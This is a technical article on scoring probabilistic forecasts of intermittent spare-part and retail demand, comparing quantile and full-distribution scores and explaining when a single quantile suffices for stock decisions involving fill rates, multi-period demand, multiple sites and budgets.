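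Scoring is also harder when demand comes in whole units, because a quantile can cover more periods than its target level. For the example part, a stock of three covers 93% of periods and a stock of four covers 96%, so no whole number covers exactly 95%. The gap is wider at lower levels. The median is zero, which covers 70% of periods rather than 50%. On Chung and colleagues' average gap, even the true distribution has an error of about 0.26 for this part, while a perfect forecast of a continuous quantity would have an error of zero.

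Counting the outcomes strictly below the forecast as well solves this problem. A correct 95% quantile has at least 95% of outcomes at or below it and at most 95% strictly below it. A forecast of four units passes, because 96% of outcomes are at or below four and 93% are strictly below it.

### Too few exceedances

Even a suitable check needs data, and upper quantiles leave little to work with. Over 60 months, demand should exceed a correct 95% quantile about three times. The standard error of the observed coverage is

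√(0.95 × 0.05 / 60) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points, if months are independent. About one correct forecast in 22 would show no exceedances at all. A forecast that is really the 90% quantile should show six, but there is a 14% chance that it shows three or fewer and looks at least as good as it should. Getting the standard error down to one point would take 475 months, or nearly 40 years.

The shortage is worse for total demand over the protection period, the quantity planners need. Sixty months contain only eight separate seven-month periods, and demand should exceed a correct 95% quantile in 0.4 of them on average. Overlapping periods give more data points, but they share most of their months, so they add much less information than the same number of separate periods would.

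Pinball loss has the same problem. Suppose a firm compares stocks of three and four for the example part over 60 independent protection periods. The loss for a stock of four is 0.95 lower in each period with demand above three and 0.05 higher in every other period. Its total loss is therefore lower only if demand exceeds three in at least four periods. A stock of four is the better choice, but it has only a 61% chance of scoring better. There is a 19% chance of a tie and a 20% chance that the firm picks the wrong stock.

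Firms usually respond by pooling items. A thousand parts with 60 months each should produce about 3,000 exceedances of the 95% quantile, enough to show whether a method is biased on average. But pooling can't show that the stock level for a particular part is right, because pooled coverage is also 95% if half of the parts have 90% coverage and the other half 100%. Demand for different parts also tends to rise together, for instance when a fleet flies more hours, so 1,000 parts provide less information than 1,000 independent series would.

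### Spare parts at the 95%, 97.5% and 99% levels

The quantile level also affects how well a score separates good forecasts from useless ones. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, tested forecasts of monthly demand for 5,000 spare parts of Britain's Royal Air Force. One benchmark was a forecast of zero at every level. With monthly updates, its pinball loss at the 90% level was 0.480, the lowest of any method, compared with 0.486 for their own model.

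In the test data, 91.9% of months had no demand, so zero is the correct 90% quantile of the pooled record. A forecast of zero covers 91.9% of the months, close to the 90% target, but none of the months in which someone needed a part. If every part had the same, independent 8.1% chance of demand each month, the chance of some demand over a seven-month protection period would be about 45%, so a stock of zero would be far too low.

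The zero forecast loses its advantage above the 90% level. Its loss is τ times average demand, so it rises with the level τ, while the loss of a correct forecast shrinks towards zero. The next table gives losses for the RAF parts and for 2,509 car parts, in a test without monthly updates. EBB is Bai and Chu's model, which shares information between parts, while Damato and colleagues' TweedieGP is fitted to each part separately. The Croston row shows results for Croston's forecast plus a margin based on past errors.

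| Method | RAF, 95% | RAF, 97.5% | RAF, 99% | Car parts, 95% | Car parts, 97.5% | Car parts, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero every month | 0.507 | 0.520 | 0.529 | 0.710 | 0.729 | 0.740 |
| Croston with margin | 0.488 | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.413 | 0.290 | 0.168 |
| ARIMA | 0.460 | 0.395 | 0.356 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| TweedieGP | 0.462 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.355 | 0.222 | 0.128 |
| EBB | 0.461 | 0.364 | 0.246 | 0.365 | 0.251 | 0.144 |

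On the RAF parts, a forecast of zero ranks last of all the methods at 95%. Bai and Chu write that from that level up it stays behind every method that forecasts some demand, but in their figures for 97.5% it beats all five classical forecasts with added margins, including Croston's. They attribute the weakness of these five methods in the far tail to a lack of data for setting the margins. This is the same shortage of exceedances, here affecting how the forecasts are fitted.

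On the RAF parts, ARIMA has the lowest loss at the 95% level, TweedieGP at 97.5% and EBB at 99%. The leads at 95% and 99% are only 0.001, too small to mean much. But ARIMA, which is level with the other two at 95%, has a loss more than 40% higher than theirs at 99%. A firm stocking these parts would therefore have little reason to prefer any of the three for a 95% target, but good reason to avoid ARIMA for a 99% target. On the car parts, TweedieGP has the lowest loss at all three levels.

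### Rankings across four levels

In *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2022) found larger changes in a test of 12 individual methods. They turned each point forecast into a quantile by adding the matching quantile of its past errors, and scored the quantiles on the RAF parts over 12 months and on the 30,490 product-store series of the M5 over 28 days. The table shows some of the RAF results. ADIDA forecasts demand over longer blocks of time, then splits it up, and IMAPA combines several block lengths. FIDE, Li and colleagues' own method, combines all 12 forecasts with weights that depend on features of the series, such as how long it has gone without a sale.

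| Method | 75% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's demand | 1.395 | 1.296 | 0.455 | 0.183 |
| ADIDA | 0.583 | 0.560 | 0.405 | 0.343 |
| IMAPA | 0.404 | 0.455 | 0.367 | 0.217 |
| Croston's method | 0.404 | 0.447 | 0.348 | 0.192 |
| FIDE | 0.402 | 0.446 | 0.340 | 0.182 |

Repeating last month's demand ranks last among the 12 individual methods at the first three levels but first at 99.5%. IMAPA ties for first at 75% but ranks tenth at 97.5%. ADIDA had the best average rank for point forecasts on these parts, so a firm that chose its method by point accuracy would have picked it. At 99.5%, a very high service target, ADIDA ranks last, with a loss nearly twice that of the best method.

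The M5 series show a similar reversal among the competition's leading methods. The third-ranked method scores better than the second-ranked one at the 75% quantile (0.513 against 0.610) but worse at the 99.5% quantile (0.070 against 0.055), where it scores worse even than a forecast based on sales from the same weekday a week earlier (0.063).

Some of these changes may come from how Li and colleagues built the quantiles. Each RAF part has only 84 months of data, so its 99.5% quantile depends almost entirely on the one or two largest past errors. FIDE avoids the worst reversals because it fits its weights separately for each level. On the RAF parts, either FIDE or a close variant has the lowest loss at all four levels. Its lead over the best individual method is small, with a loss of 0.182 at the 99.5% level against 0.183 for repeating last month's demand.

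## When the overall score and the stock level disagree

A planner who stocks to the 95% quantile uses one number from the forecast, but the ranked probability score and the logarithmic score evaluate the whole distribution. Boylan and Syntetos (2006) objected to using such scores to judge forecasts for stock control in *Accuracy and accuracy-implication metrics for intermittent demand*, published in the same issue of Foresight as Willemain's article. According to Wang and colleagues, Boylan and Syntetos thought the scores could mislead and that upper quantiles might suit inventory better.

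The article distinguishes accuracy metrics from accuracy-implication metrics. The ranked probability score is an accuracy metric, while the cycle service level and fill rate are accuracy-implication metrics. Boylan and Syntetos consider both kinds important, and they hold that the right accuracy metric depends on the firm's inventory rules and on whether it is judging one item or many.

Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan (2010) took a stronger position in *Judging the judges through accuracy-implication metrics*. They concluded that a firm should always judge a forecasting method that feeds an inventory system by its consequences for stock control, because several research projects had found that the efficiency of such a system does not relate directly to standard measures of forecast accuracy. But that same year, Snyder and colleagues observed that most empirical work on intermittent demand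 had concentrated on point forecasts. Evidence that the error of a predicted mean is a poor guide to stock performance is weaker evidence against a score for the whole distribution.

By 2021 the two sides were closer. In *Accuracy and Its Implications*, Boylan and Syntetos cover the probability integral transform as a check on predicted distributions, then stock simulation as a way to assess the implications of accuracy.

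### Two imperfect forecasts for the example part

An invented case shows how the conflict can arise. Two forecasters predict demand for the example part over one protection period.

| Demand | True probability | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

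Forecast A gives the correct probabilities for demand of zero and one unit, but puts too much of the remaining probability on two units. Forecast B gives zero demand much too low a probability, but is correct from three units upwards.

A forecast's expected ranked probability score exceeds that of the true distribution by the sum of the squared gaps between their cumulative probabilities. Forecast A has gaps of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03 at two, three and four units, so its excess is 0.0070. Forecast B has gaps of 0.20 at zero and 0.05 at one, so its excess is 0.0425, six times as large. A also has the better logarithmic score, with an excess of 0.061 against B's 0.097.

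B gives the better stock level despite its worse scores. A's cumulative probability reaches 0.96 at two units, so its 95% quantile is two. B's reaches 0.93 at three units and 0.96 at four, so its 95% quantile is four, which is correct. A firm that chose A for its better scores would pay an expected 5.54 per protection period, a third more than the 4.14 it would pay with B. Its cycle service level would be 90% instead of 96%, and its fill rate 68.2% instead of 93.9%.

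Willemain's chi-square comparison can hide A's error. On the record of 100 protection periods used earlier to test the Poisson forecast, with all six demand levels kept separate, the statistic is 16.8 for A and 18.0 for B, both above the 5% threshold of 11.1. But A expects only two periods with a demand of three and one each with four and five, so an analyst who follows the textbook advice on sparse categories would merge all demands of two or more. A's statistic then falls to zero, because its only error was in how it divided probability among those demands, which is also the part of the forecast that sets the stock. B's statistic is still 16.8, against a new threshold of 6.0.

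The two forecasts suit planners with different critical ratios. A gives the best stock level for critical ratios up to 0.90 but too low a level between 0.90 and 0.99. B gives the best level above 0.90 but recommends one unit too many between 0.50 and 0.70 and between 0.80 and 0.85. The ranked probability score averages costs over all critical ratios, and B gives the wrong level over 25% of that range, compared with 9% for A.

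A is the better forecast for some firms. If a missing unit cost 3 and a surplus unit cost 2, the critical ratio would be 0.60 and the best stock would be zero. Using A would lead the firm to stock nothing, at an expected cost of 1.98, while using B would lead it to stock one unit, at an expected cost of 2.48. This supports Boylan and Syntetos's point about inventory rules. Nobody can say whether A or B is better for stock control until the firm has specified its target.

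### Conflicts need imperfect forecasts

The conflict arises only because neither forecast is correct. The true distribution would do at least as well as either forecast on every proper score, and it would give the best stock level at every critical ratio. A firm that had the true distribution among its candidates, and enough data to recognise it, would never have to choose between a good score and a good stock level.

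*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* gives more general conditions under which all suitable scores rank forecasts in the same order. Every forecaster must use a correctly specified model with no error in its estimated parameters, and the forecasters' information must be nested, meaning that of any two forecasters, one knows everything the other knows. If any condition fails, the ranking generally depends on which score the firm uses, even among proper scores.

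Demand forecasters rarely meet the conditions. A forecaster with 60 months of records for a part that seldom sells cannot avoid estimation error, and nobody knows that demand follows a negative binomial or any other textbook distribution. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) argues that when no candidate model is true, a forecaster should estimate the model with a score that rewards the kind of accuracy the problem requires. The objection therefore applies to the forecasts that firms have to compare, because those forecasts are imperfect.

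### How far a good distribution limits the cost

In their study of car parts, Snyder and colleagues "completely" accepted the call for stock metrics, but scored the predicted distribution directly because stock metrics depend on it. They added that predicted distributions are also useful for count problems outside inventory control, and that they had no data on the parts' costs and lead times.

Missing costs and service targets are a strong practical reason to score the whole distribution. A researcher who has neither would have to invent one to calculate a stock metric, and the result could depend on that choice, as it does for A and B. This reason applies more to researchers who publish comparisons for many unknown users than to a firm that knows its own costs.

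The argument that stock metrics depend on the distribution is true but doesn't settle the matter. The stock level depends only on where the predicted cumulative probability reaches the target, so a forecast can be closer to the truth overall and still give a worse stock level. But a small overall error does put a ceiling on the extra cost. Let F be the true cumulative probability and G the predicted one. A planner who follows A stocks two units too few, because at two and at three units G is above 0.95 while F is below it. Each missing unit adds

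(cu + co) × (0.95 − F(x))

to the expected cost, where x is the stock before adding that unit. Since 0.95 lies between F(x) and G(x), this is never more than (cu + co) × (G(x) − F(x)). For A, the extra costs are 20 × 0.05 and 20 × 0.02, or 1.40 in total, and the ceiling is 20 × (0.06 + 0.05), or 2.20.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling in terms of the ranked probability score. If a forecast leads to a stock level that is wrong by n units, the extra cost is at most

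(cu + co) × √(n × excess score).

With an excess of 0.0070 and an error of two units, the ceiling is 20 × √0.014, or 2.37. A distribution that is close enough to the truth must therefore give a stock level that costs little more than the best one, which supports Snyder and colleagues. But the ceiling is too loose to help much here. A's expected score is only 1.3% above the true distribution's, yet the ceiling still allows a cost 57% above the minimum. It also rises with the unit costs, so it is least useful for parts where mistakes are most expensive.

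Another reason for a firm to keep both kinds of measure is that, if service falls short, it can't tell from a stock metric alone whether the forecast or the ordering process is to blame. *Accuracy and Its Implications* notes that the forecasting method is only one of the factors that affect stock performance. Kolassa, who advocates scoring full distributions, ended his 2016 talk by advising forecasters to assess the consequences of their forecasts. He noted that these usually include later steps such as optimising replenishment. Wang and colleagues found a trade-off between forecasting and inventory performance in real sales data too.

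### Why discarding low demand fails

Scoring forecasts only on periods with a demand of two or more is an unreliable remedy, because it can rank a wrong forecast above the true distribution. On those periods, B's average ranked probability score is 2.09, which is better than A's 2.54 and the true distribution's 2.41, so the firm would choose B. B scores best because it underestimates the probability of zero demand, and dropping every period without demand removes the penalty for that error.

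A worse forecast, exactly three units in every period, would do better still on the periods that remain. It would average 1.07 on them, less than half the true distribution's score. Over all periods, it would average 2.56, against 0.53 for the true distribution.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why this happens. Dropping the periods without high demand ranks forecasts the same way as multiplying each period's score by one if demand was high and by zero otherwise. The forecast with the best expected score is then proportional to the true probabilities multiplied by those weights. For the example part, it would give demands of two, three, four and five units probabilities of 0.33, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.27, and would rule out zero and one. A firm with a critical ratio of 0.60 would stock four units using that forecast, when its best stock is zero.

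In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, one forecaster knew the correct distribution for each period, and an "extremist" shifted that distribution upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. Over all periods, the correct forecast averaged a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The reversal disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, because the correct forecast was then close to the outcome even in extreme cases. Intermittent demand is hard to predict, so a firm has reason to expect the reversal.

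The same thing happened with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues used the CRPS and the logarithmic score to compare four models' forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011, one and four quarters ahead. A model with changing parameters and volatility scored best in all eight comparisons. When only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation were kept, it scored worse than a simple model with constant volatility in all eight. All four models also appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

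A firm can safely select periods by the forecast instead of the outcome, because the forecast was known before the demand. If a forecaster predicted unusually high demand for certain months, the firm can check whether demand in those months matched the stated probabilities. Scores for point forecasts are harder to adapt to extremes. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do it, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later proposed a method that still averages over the same events for every forecaster.

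### Weighted scores that remain proper

The ranked probability score allows the firm to put the weight on demand levels instead of outcomes. Every period then counts, including those without demand, but the score gives more importance to some parts of the forecast. According to scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules*, a page of software documentation, Matheson and Winkler suggested this when they introduced the CRPS in 1976. Gneiting and Ranjan developed the threshold-weighted CRPS in 2011. Its version for counts is

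Σ w(x) × (G(x) − 1[y ≤ x])², summed over x = 0, 1, 2, …

where w(x) is a weight of zero or more that the firm fixes in advance. The weight only multiplies the expected squared gap at each level, so that gap is still smallest when G(x) equals the true F(x). The true distribution therefore has the best expected score and the rule remains proper. This fails when the weight depends on y, because the weight then changes how often each outcome counts.

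The next table gives the example part a weight of one for x of two or more and zero below that.

| Forecast | RPS, all periods | RPS, only periods with demand of two or more | Threshold-weighted RPS, all periods | 95% quantile | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.531 | 2.41 | 0.194 | 4 | 4.14 |
| A | 0.538 | 2.54 | 0.201 | 2 | 5.54 |
| B | 0.574 | 2.09 | 0.194 | 4 | 4.14 |
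| Exactly three units | 2.560 | 1.07 | 1.010 | 3 | 4.54 |

The weighted score ranks B ahead of A but ties B with the true distribution, because the two have the same cumulative probabilities from two units upwards. Lerch and colleagues therefore suggest weights that decline gradually below the threshold instead of dropping to zero. With a weight of 0.05 at zero units and 1 everywhere else, the excess is 0.0070 for A, 0.0045 for B and zero only for the true distribution.

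Even the threshold-weighted score doesn't always rank forecasts by cost. In the last row, a forecast of exactly three units has by far the worst score but leads to a cheaper stock level than forecast A. This can happen because the score depends on the cumulative probabilities at all levels from two units upwards, while the stock level depends only on where they pass 0.95.

The quantile-weighted CRPS applies the same idea to quantile levels:

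2 × ∫ v(τ) × (pinball loss of the τ quantile) dτ, from 0 to 1.

A sum of pinball losses with fixed, non-negative weights is proper because the true quantile minimises the expected loss at every level. Equal weights give the ordinary CRPS, and putting all the weight on the 95% level gives the pinball loss for that quantile. A firm whose items have different critical ratios can choose weights between these extremes. If the ratios all lie above 0.90, for example, it can give levels above 0.90 a weight of one and the others zero, which makes A's excess 0.0070 and B's zero.

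A mild weighting toward the upper quantiles may not change which forecast scores better. With a weight of τ², the 95% level counts about 3.6 times as much as the median, but A still scores better, with an excess of 0.006 compared with 0.015 for B. A firm can weight each level by the number of its items with that critical ratio, giving more weight to items with higher unit costs. This avoids an arbitrary choice of curve, and the score then approximates the firm's total cost.

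Quantile weights are usually easier for a stock planner to set than threshold weights. A threshold of nine units might be extreme for one part and routine for another, or change from one to the other between summer and winter, while a 95% target means the same thing for every part and season.

The logarithmic score also has a weighted form, the censored likelihood score of Diks and colleagues. With a threshold of two units, the score is −log p(y) when demand y is two or more. Otherwise it is minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecast gave to zero and one. This merges the low demand levels into one category and keeps the high ones separate, the reverse of merging sparse categories in a chi-square test. Under this score, B's excess is 0.017 and A's is 0.061. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* extends this merging to other proper scores, with the threshold-weighted CRPS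 as a special case for some weight functions.

### Weights do not add data

A weighted score still needs some high demands to show which forecast is better. If no demand in the record exceeds the threshold, the forecast with the lowest probability of high demand scores best, whether or not that probability is accurate.

Over the eight separate protection periods in 60 months of data, there is a 43% chance that demand for the example part never exceeds two units. In that case A has the better threshold-weighted score, because it predicted fewer high demands. If demand exceeds two units even once, B has the better score. The firm therefore has a 57% chance of picking B, the right forecast, which is only a little better than a coin toss. The pinball loss at the 95% level ranks the two forecasts the same way in every case, so a single quantile is no more reliable here.

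Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighting makes it easier to detect the better forecast. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that if one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the likelihoods of all the data under each forecast. The difference between their total logarithmic scores measures how these likelihoods compare, and in that case giving low outcomes less weight can only discard information.

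The lemma doesn't apply to A and B, since neither is the true distribution. Lerch and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two imperfect forecasts that differed only above zero, using 100 observations. With normally distributed data, two of the weighted scores detected the better forecast more often as the threshold rose. With heavier-tailed data, all the weighted scores eventually stopped detecting it, and those same two increasingly favoured the forecast whose tail was too thin. The heavier-tailed case is more worrying for spare parts, where forecasts often understate high demand.

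*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted scores are useful when only one region of outcomes matters, because a forecast that does well there can score well even if it does badly elsewhere. B is such a forecast, and a firm with a 95% target that used unweighted scores would choose A more and more reliably as data accumulated. With a short record, though, the weighted result is unreliable if demand has rarely exceeded the threshold. The firm can lower the threshold or pool similar parts, as it would when checking a single quantile.

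## What a single quantile leaves out

A firm with a 95% target can set its stock from one number per item, the 95% quantile. In his 2016 article, Kolassa called for forecasting entire distributions, because point forecasts are insufficient and approximations for continuous quantities do not work for low daily sales counts. In his talk on the article, he said that a mean forecast would not help anyone set safety stocks or plan for different scenarios.

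That is a good argument against forecasting only the mean. But Boylan and Syntetos had recommended upper quantiles, which already reflect how much demand varies. Wang and colleagues credit Kolassa with the claim that a single quantile may not be enough. Whether it is enough depends on what the planner has to decide.

### Fill rate

Demand for the example part reaches five units in 4% of protection periods. Suppose it reached 20 units in those periods instead, perhaps because a customer sometimes overhauls a whole fleet at once.

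| | Largest demand 5 | Largest demand 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean demand | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| 95% quantile | 4 | 4 |
| Cycle service level with four in stock | 96% | 96% |
| Expected shortage with four in stock | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Fill rate with four in stock | 93.9% | 49.2% |
| Smallest stock with a 90% fill rate | 4 | 17 |

The quantile and the cycle service level stay the same because they depend only on how often demand exceeds four units. The fill rate also depends on how far demand exceeds four, and here it drops by almost half.

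If a shortage costs 19 per unit and a surplus costs 1, four units is still the cheapest stock level for the 20-unit part. The expected cost rises from 4.14 to 15.54, but stocking a fifth unit would add another 0.20. A planner who minimises these costs therefore needs only the 95% quantile. A planner with a 90% fill-rate target needs 17 units, and no quantile of this distribution equals 17, because the quantiles are four or less up to the 96% level and 20 above it.

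*Extensions to the Guaranteed Service Model for Industrial Applications* (2023) notes that fill rates are more widely used in industry than cycle service levels. Its planning model searches for the lowest cycle service level that meets a fill-rate target, using a safety factor to link the two. The result depends on the assumed shape of the demand distribution. Under a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the 20-unit part, about seven units would appear to give a 90% fill rate, but they would actually fill 59% of demand.

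*Validation of Inventory models for Single-echelon Supply Chain using Discrete-event Simulation* (2018) writes the expected shortage, on which the fill rate depends, as an integral over all demand above the reorder point, which requires the whole upper tail. There is also a way to calculate it from below:

expected shortage = mean demand − stock + expected surplus.

For the 20-unit part this gives 1.26 − 4 + 3.38 = 0.64. The expected surplus depends only on the probabilities of demand below four, so those probabilities and the mean are enough. But the rare large orders contribute 0.80 of the mean of 1.26, so a forecaster who misjudges their size will get both the mean and the fill rate wrong.

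*Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) describes a consumer-goods company that calculates its safety stock to meet a cycle service level, while its customers judge it by the fill rate. The paper proposes instead fitting a distribution to each product's forecast errors and deriving the safety stock from the expected shortage.

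### Demand over several days

Adding up the quantiles of separate periods fails, as the monthly example in the first section showed. Complete distributions for separate periods don't solve the problem either. Suppose an item's daily demand is ten units with probability 0.04 and otherwise zero, so its 95% quantile is zero every day. Every row of the next table has this same daily distribution and a mean weekly demand of 2.8 units. Only the relationship between the days changes.

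| How orders arrive | Weeks without demand | 95% quantile for the week | 99% quantile for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently each day | 75% | 10 | 20 |
| At most one order a week | 72% | 10 | 10 |
| On all seven days or none | 96% | 0 | 70 |

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many patterns of demand over time share the same distribution for each separate period but differ in the distribution of total demand. It recommends models that simulate complete future paths. A planner with 1,000 simulated weeks can add up the demand in each week and take the 950th smallest total as the 95% quantile. *PathFM* (2026) introduces a model of this kind and points out that training on the pinball loss of separate time steps doesn't determine cumulative demand.

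Such forecasts are still uncommon among general-purpose models. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, which developers train on many series to forecast new ones. Two-thirds produced only point forecasts or a separate distribution for each period.

The planner therefore needs either a forecast of total demand or a model of how demand in the different periods is related. This is a stronger reason to forecast over the right period than to forecast a whole distribution, since one quantile of weekly demand is more useful for a weekly order than seven complete daily distributions.

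Forecast errors are often correlated from one period to the next. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues found strong positive correlation between errors in consecutive weeks for about half of the 153 products they examined, averaging 0.35 within that half. If the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, the standard deviation of the error over four weeks is about 29% larger than the textbook square-root rule gives. The researchers avoid the rule by measuring errors in the cumulative forecast, using the forecasts that were available when the company had to order.

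In *Retail forecasting*, Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018) also say that retailers need either quantiles of cumulative demand or a way to combine the distributions of separate periods. They believe most commercial systems use incorrect formulas for these quantiles, although they call the evidence anecdotal. One retailer they studied measured all its forecast errors one period ahead, even though its orders had longer lead times.

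The length of the protection period can vary too. Kolassa notes that some stores receive deliveries every day and others only on certain days of the week. A store with deliveries on Mondays and Thursdays has to cover three days after the Monday delivery and four after the Thursday delivery, so it needs two quantiles even with a single service target.

An unreliable supplier makes the length of the protection period uncertain. Suppose the item with orders of ten, arriving independently each day, usually has a protection period of seven days, but one time in ten it lasts 28 days. The average is about nine days, and the 95% quantile of demand over nine days is ten units, but over the actual mixture of periods it is 20. A forecaster must either combine the demand distributions for both lengths or estimate the quantile from past periods that include the long ones. At the company Fernández-Palacios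 and colleagues studied, this uncertainty would have mattered little, since lead times accounted for less than 4% of total variance.

### Demand at several sites

Retailers typically use daily forecasts for each store to replenish stores, and weekly forecasts for the region to replenish regional warehouses. In *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), Kolassa points out that the 95% quantile of total demand at several sites is almost always smaller than the sum of each site's 95% quantile.

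Two depots that each stock the example part to its 95% quantile hold eight units in total. If demand at the two is independent, the 95% quantile of their combined demand is only five, so a warehouse serving both could hold three fewer units. If the depots always had the same demand, the warehouse would need all eight.

For very slow items, the relationship can reverse, so that the quantile of total demand exceeds the sum of the depots' quantiles. If each of two depots independently has a 4% chance of needing one unit and otherwise needs none, both 95% quantiles are zero. But the chance that at least one depot needs a unit is 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of the total is one.

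The mean of total demand is the sum of the means at each site, however demand at the sites is related, but this generally isn't true of medians. Kolassa gives an example of two skewed series that each have a median of 1.68, which sum to 3.36. The median of their total is 3.67 if the series are uncorrelated, 3.42 if they have a strong positive correlation and 3.83 if they have a strong negative one. He argues that forecasters should predict the joint distribution of demand at all sites, but adds that methods for scoring such forecasts are still at an early stage.

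A planner who stocks only the regional warehouse can forecast one quantile of regional demand directly, without the joint distribution of demand across stores. A firm deciding how much to keep at each store and how much at the warehouse does need the joint distribution, because it has to know how often the stores run short at the same time.

### Targets that change

Kolassa's commentary on the M5 competition gives a reason why a retailer may accept a lower service level than usual during a promotion. Leftover stock can take up shelf space for a long time afterwards. Promotions also change the variance of demand, so the retailer needs a new forecast as well as a new service-level target.

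Different decisions about one product can also call for different quantiles. In *Distribution-Free Multi-Horizon Forecasting and Vending System*, Quenneville-Bélair, Wolff and colleagues write that Amazon staff buying a product typically look at the 50% quantile or higher, while those considering a price cut on a slow seller look at the 10% quantile or lower.

Deriving one quantile from another requires assuming a shape for the distribution. *Quantile Forecasting (2012)*, a guide from the forecasting software company Lokad, gives the rule that halving the distance to 100%, as in a move from 95% to 97.5%, doubles the safety stock. Under a normal distribution, that move raises the safety stock by only 19%. For the example part, the target rises from four units to five, and the stock held above mean demand grows by 30%. For the 20-unit part, the target rises from four to 20, and the stock above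 the mean grows almost sevenfold.

The firm needs a quantile for each service level it might use, which may be only a few. The same guide recommends dividing products into three to five service classes and gives 85%, 90% and 95% as an example. With those three classes, a firm needs three quantiles per product if products can move between classes, and one if they can't.

### Comparing order sizes

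The newsvendor rule assumes that each surplus unit costs the same. Suppose instead that the supplier takes 2 off the bill for an order of at least eight units, and the shelf is empty. The planner must compare the discount with the expected cost of stocking eight instead of four. With a shortage cost of 19 and a surplus cost of 1, the extra cost is

Σ (20 × F(x) − 19), summed over x = 4, 5, 6, 7.

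For the original example part, this comes to 3.20, so the planner should reject the discount. For the 20-unit part it is 0.80, because the extra units have a 4% chance of being needed, so the planner should accept. Both parts have the same 95% quantile, so a planner who saw only that number could not tell which order to enlarge.

To compare the two order sizes, the planner needs the cumulative probability at each level between them, here from four to seven units. The planner needs the rest of the distribution only if the firm also wants to know the expected profit. Pack sizes create similar choices, since the firm may be able to order only zero or twelve units.

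### Sharing a budget

Separate targets can also add up to more than the firm can afford. A second part might have the same purchase price and unit costs as the example part, with demand of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units at probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.14, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. Its 95% quantile is three, so the two targets together require seven units, but the firm has money for only three. Adding a unit to a stock of x reduces expected cost by 19 − 20 × F(x). The next table shows this reduction for each successive unit.

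| Unit | Example part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Second | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Third | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Buying two units of the second part and one of the example part saves 17.0, the most the budget allows. A planner who knew only the targets of four and three might instead buy two of the example part and one of the second, which would save 15.0.

The same answer follows from adding a charge λ for each unit of budget used. An extra unit is then worth buying as long as it saves more than λ, which lowers the critical ratio from cu/(cu + co) to

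(cu − λ)/(cu + co).

With λ = 3, the ratio is 16/20, and the 80% quantiles of the two parts are one and two units. The firm raises λ until the total fits the budget. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) derives this type of rule, with a single λ, for items that share limited capacity. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) uses such charges, called shadow prices, to measure the expected benefit of a slightly larger budget. In the example, money for a fourth unit would save another 2.0.

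The right quantile level for an item depends on the budget and on demand for all the other items, so the firm can't know it before solving the problem for all items together. If unit prices differ, λ is multiplied by each item's price, so items with the same shortage and surplus costs can need different quantile levels. The firm therefore needs each item's cumulative probabilities over the whole range of stock levels it might choose.

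Lokad builds its purchasing advice on this idea. Its software ranks the next unit of every product by expected return, and the customer buys from the top of the list until the budget is spent. The planner therefore sets one budget, rather than a service level for each product.

### When one quantile is enough

One quantile is enough when a planner sets the stock of one item with a fixed critical ratio, the cost per missing unit and the cost per surplus unit are both constant, and the forecast covers total demand over the protection period. Many firms try to work this way by giving each product a service target and letting software calculate the order. Boylan and Syntetos's emphasis on upper quantiles makes sense for these firms.

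The planner may not need to see every quantile used in the calculation. A forecaster can use the demand distribution for the 20-unit part to find the stock needed for a 90% fill rate, and deliver only that figure, 17. The reasons above are therefore stronger arguments for estimating more of the distribution than for delivering it. But delivering it lets the ordering system change targets, budgets or costs without another forecast. Fildes and colleagues thought separating forecasting from ordering in this way was better in theory, but in 2018 they still called it "an unrealistic aspiration".

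### How many quantiles, and at which levels

A forecaster can get close to the whole distribution by predicting many quantiles. In 2012 Lokad began forecasting one quantile per item, for a given lead time and service level. In 2015 it introduced "quantile grids", which gave a probability for almost every level of demand. According to Lokad's *Forecasting 4.0 with Probabilistic Forecasts*, the grids were several layers of quantile forecasts, and in 2016 the company replaced them with models that work with probabilities directly.

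Lokad's stated reasons overlap with the ones above. Single quantiles left customers to choose their own service levels, and didn't fit minimum orders or limited container space. Lokad also reports in *Working with uncertain futures* that its staff could no longer add or subtract forecasts after switching to quantiles. The quantile models also performed poorly for items sold once or twice a year and for service levels above 98%. This account explains why one vendor changed its method. Lokad also says that each new version performed better, but it sells the software, so its claim is not evidence of how well the methods perform.

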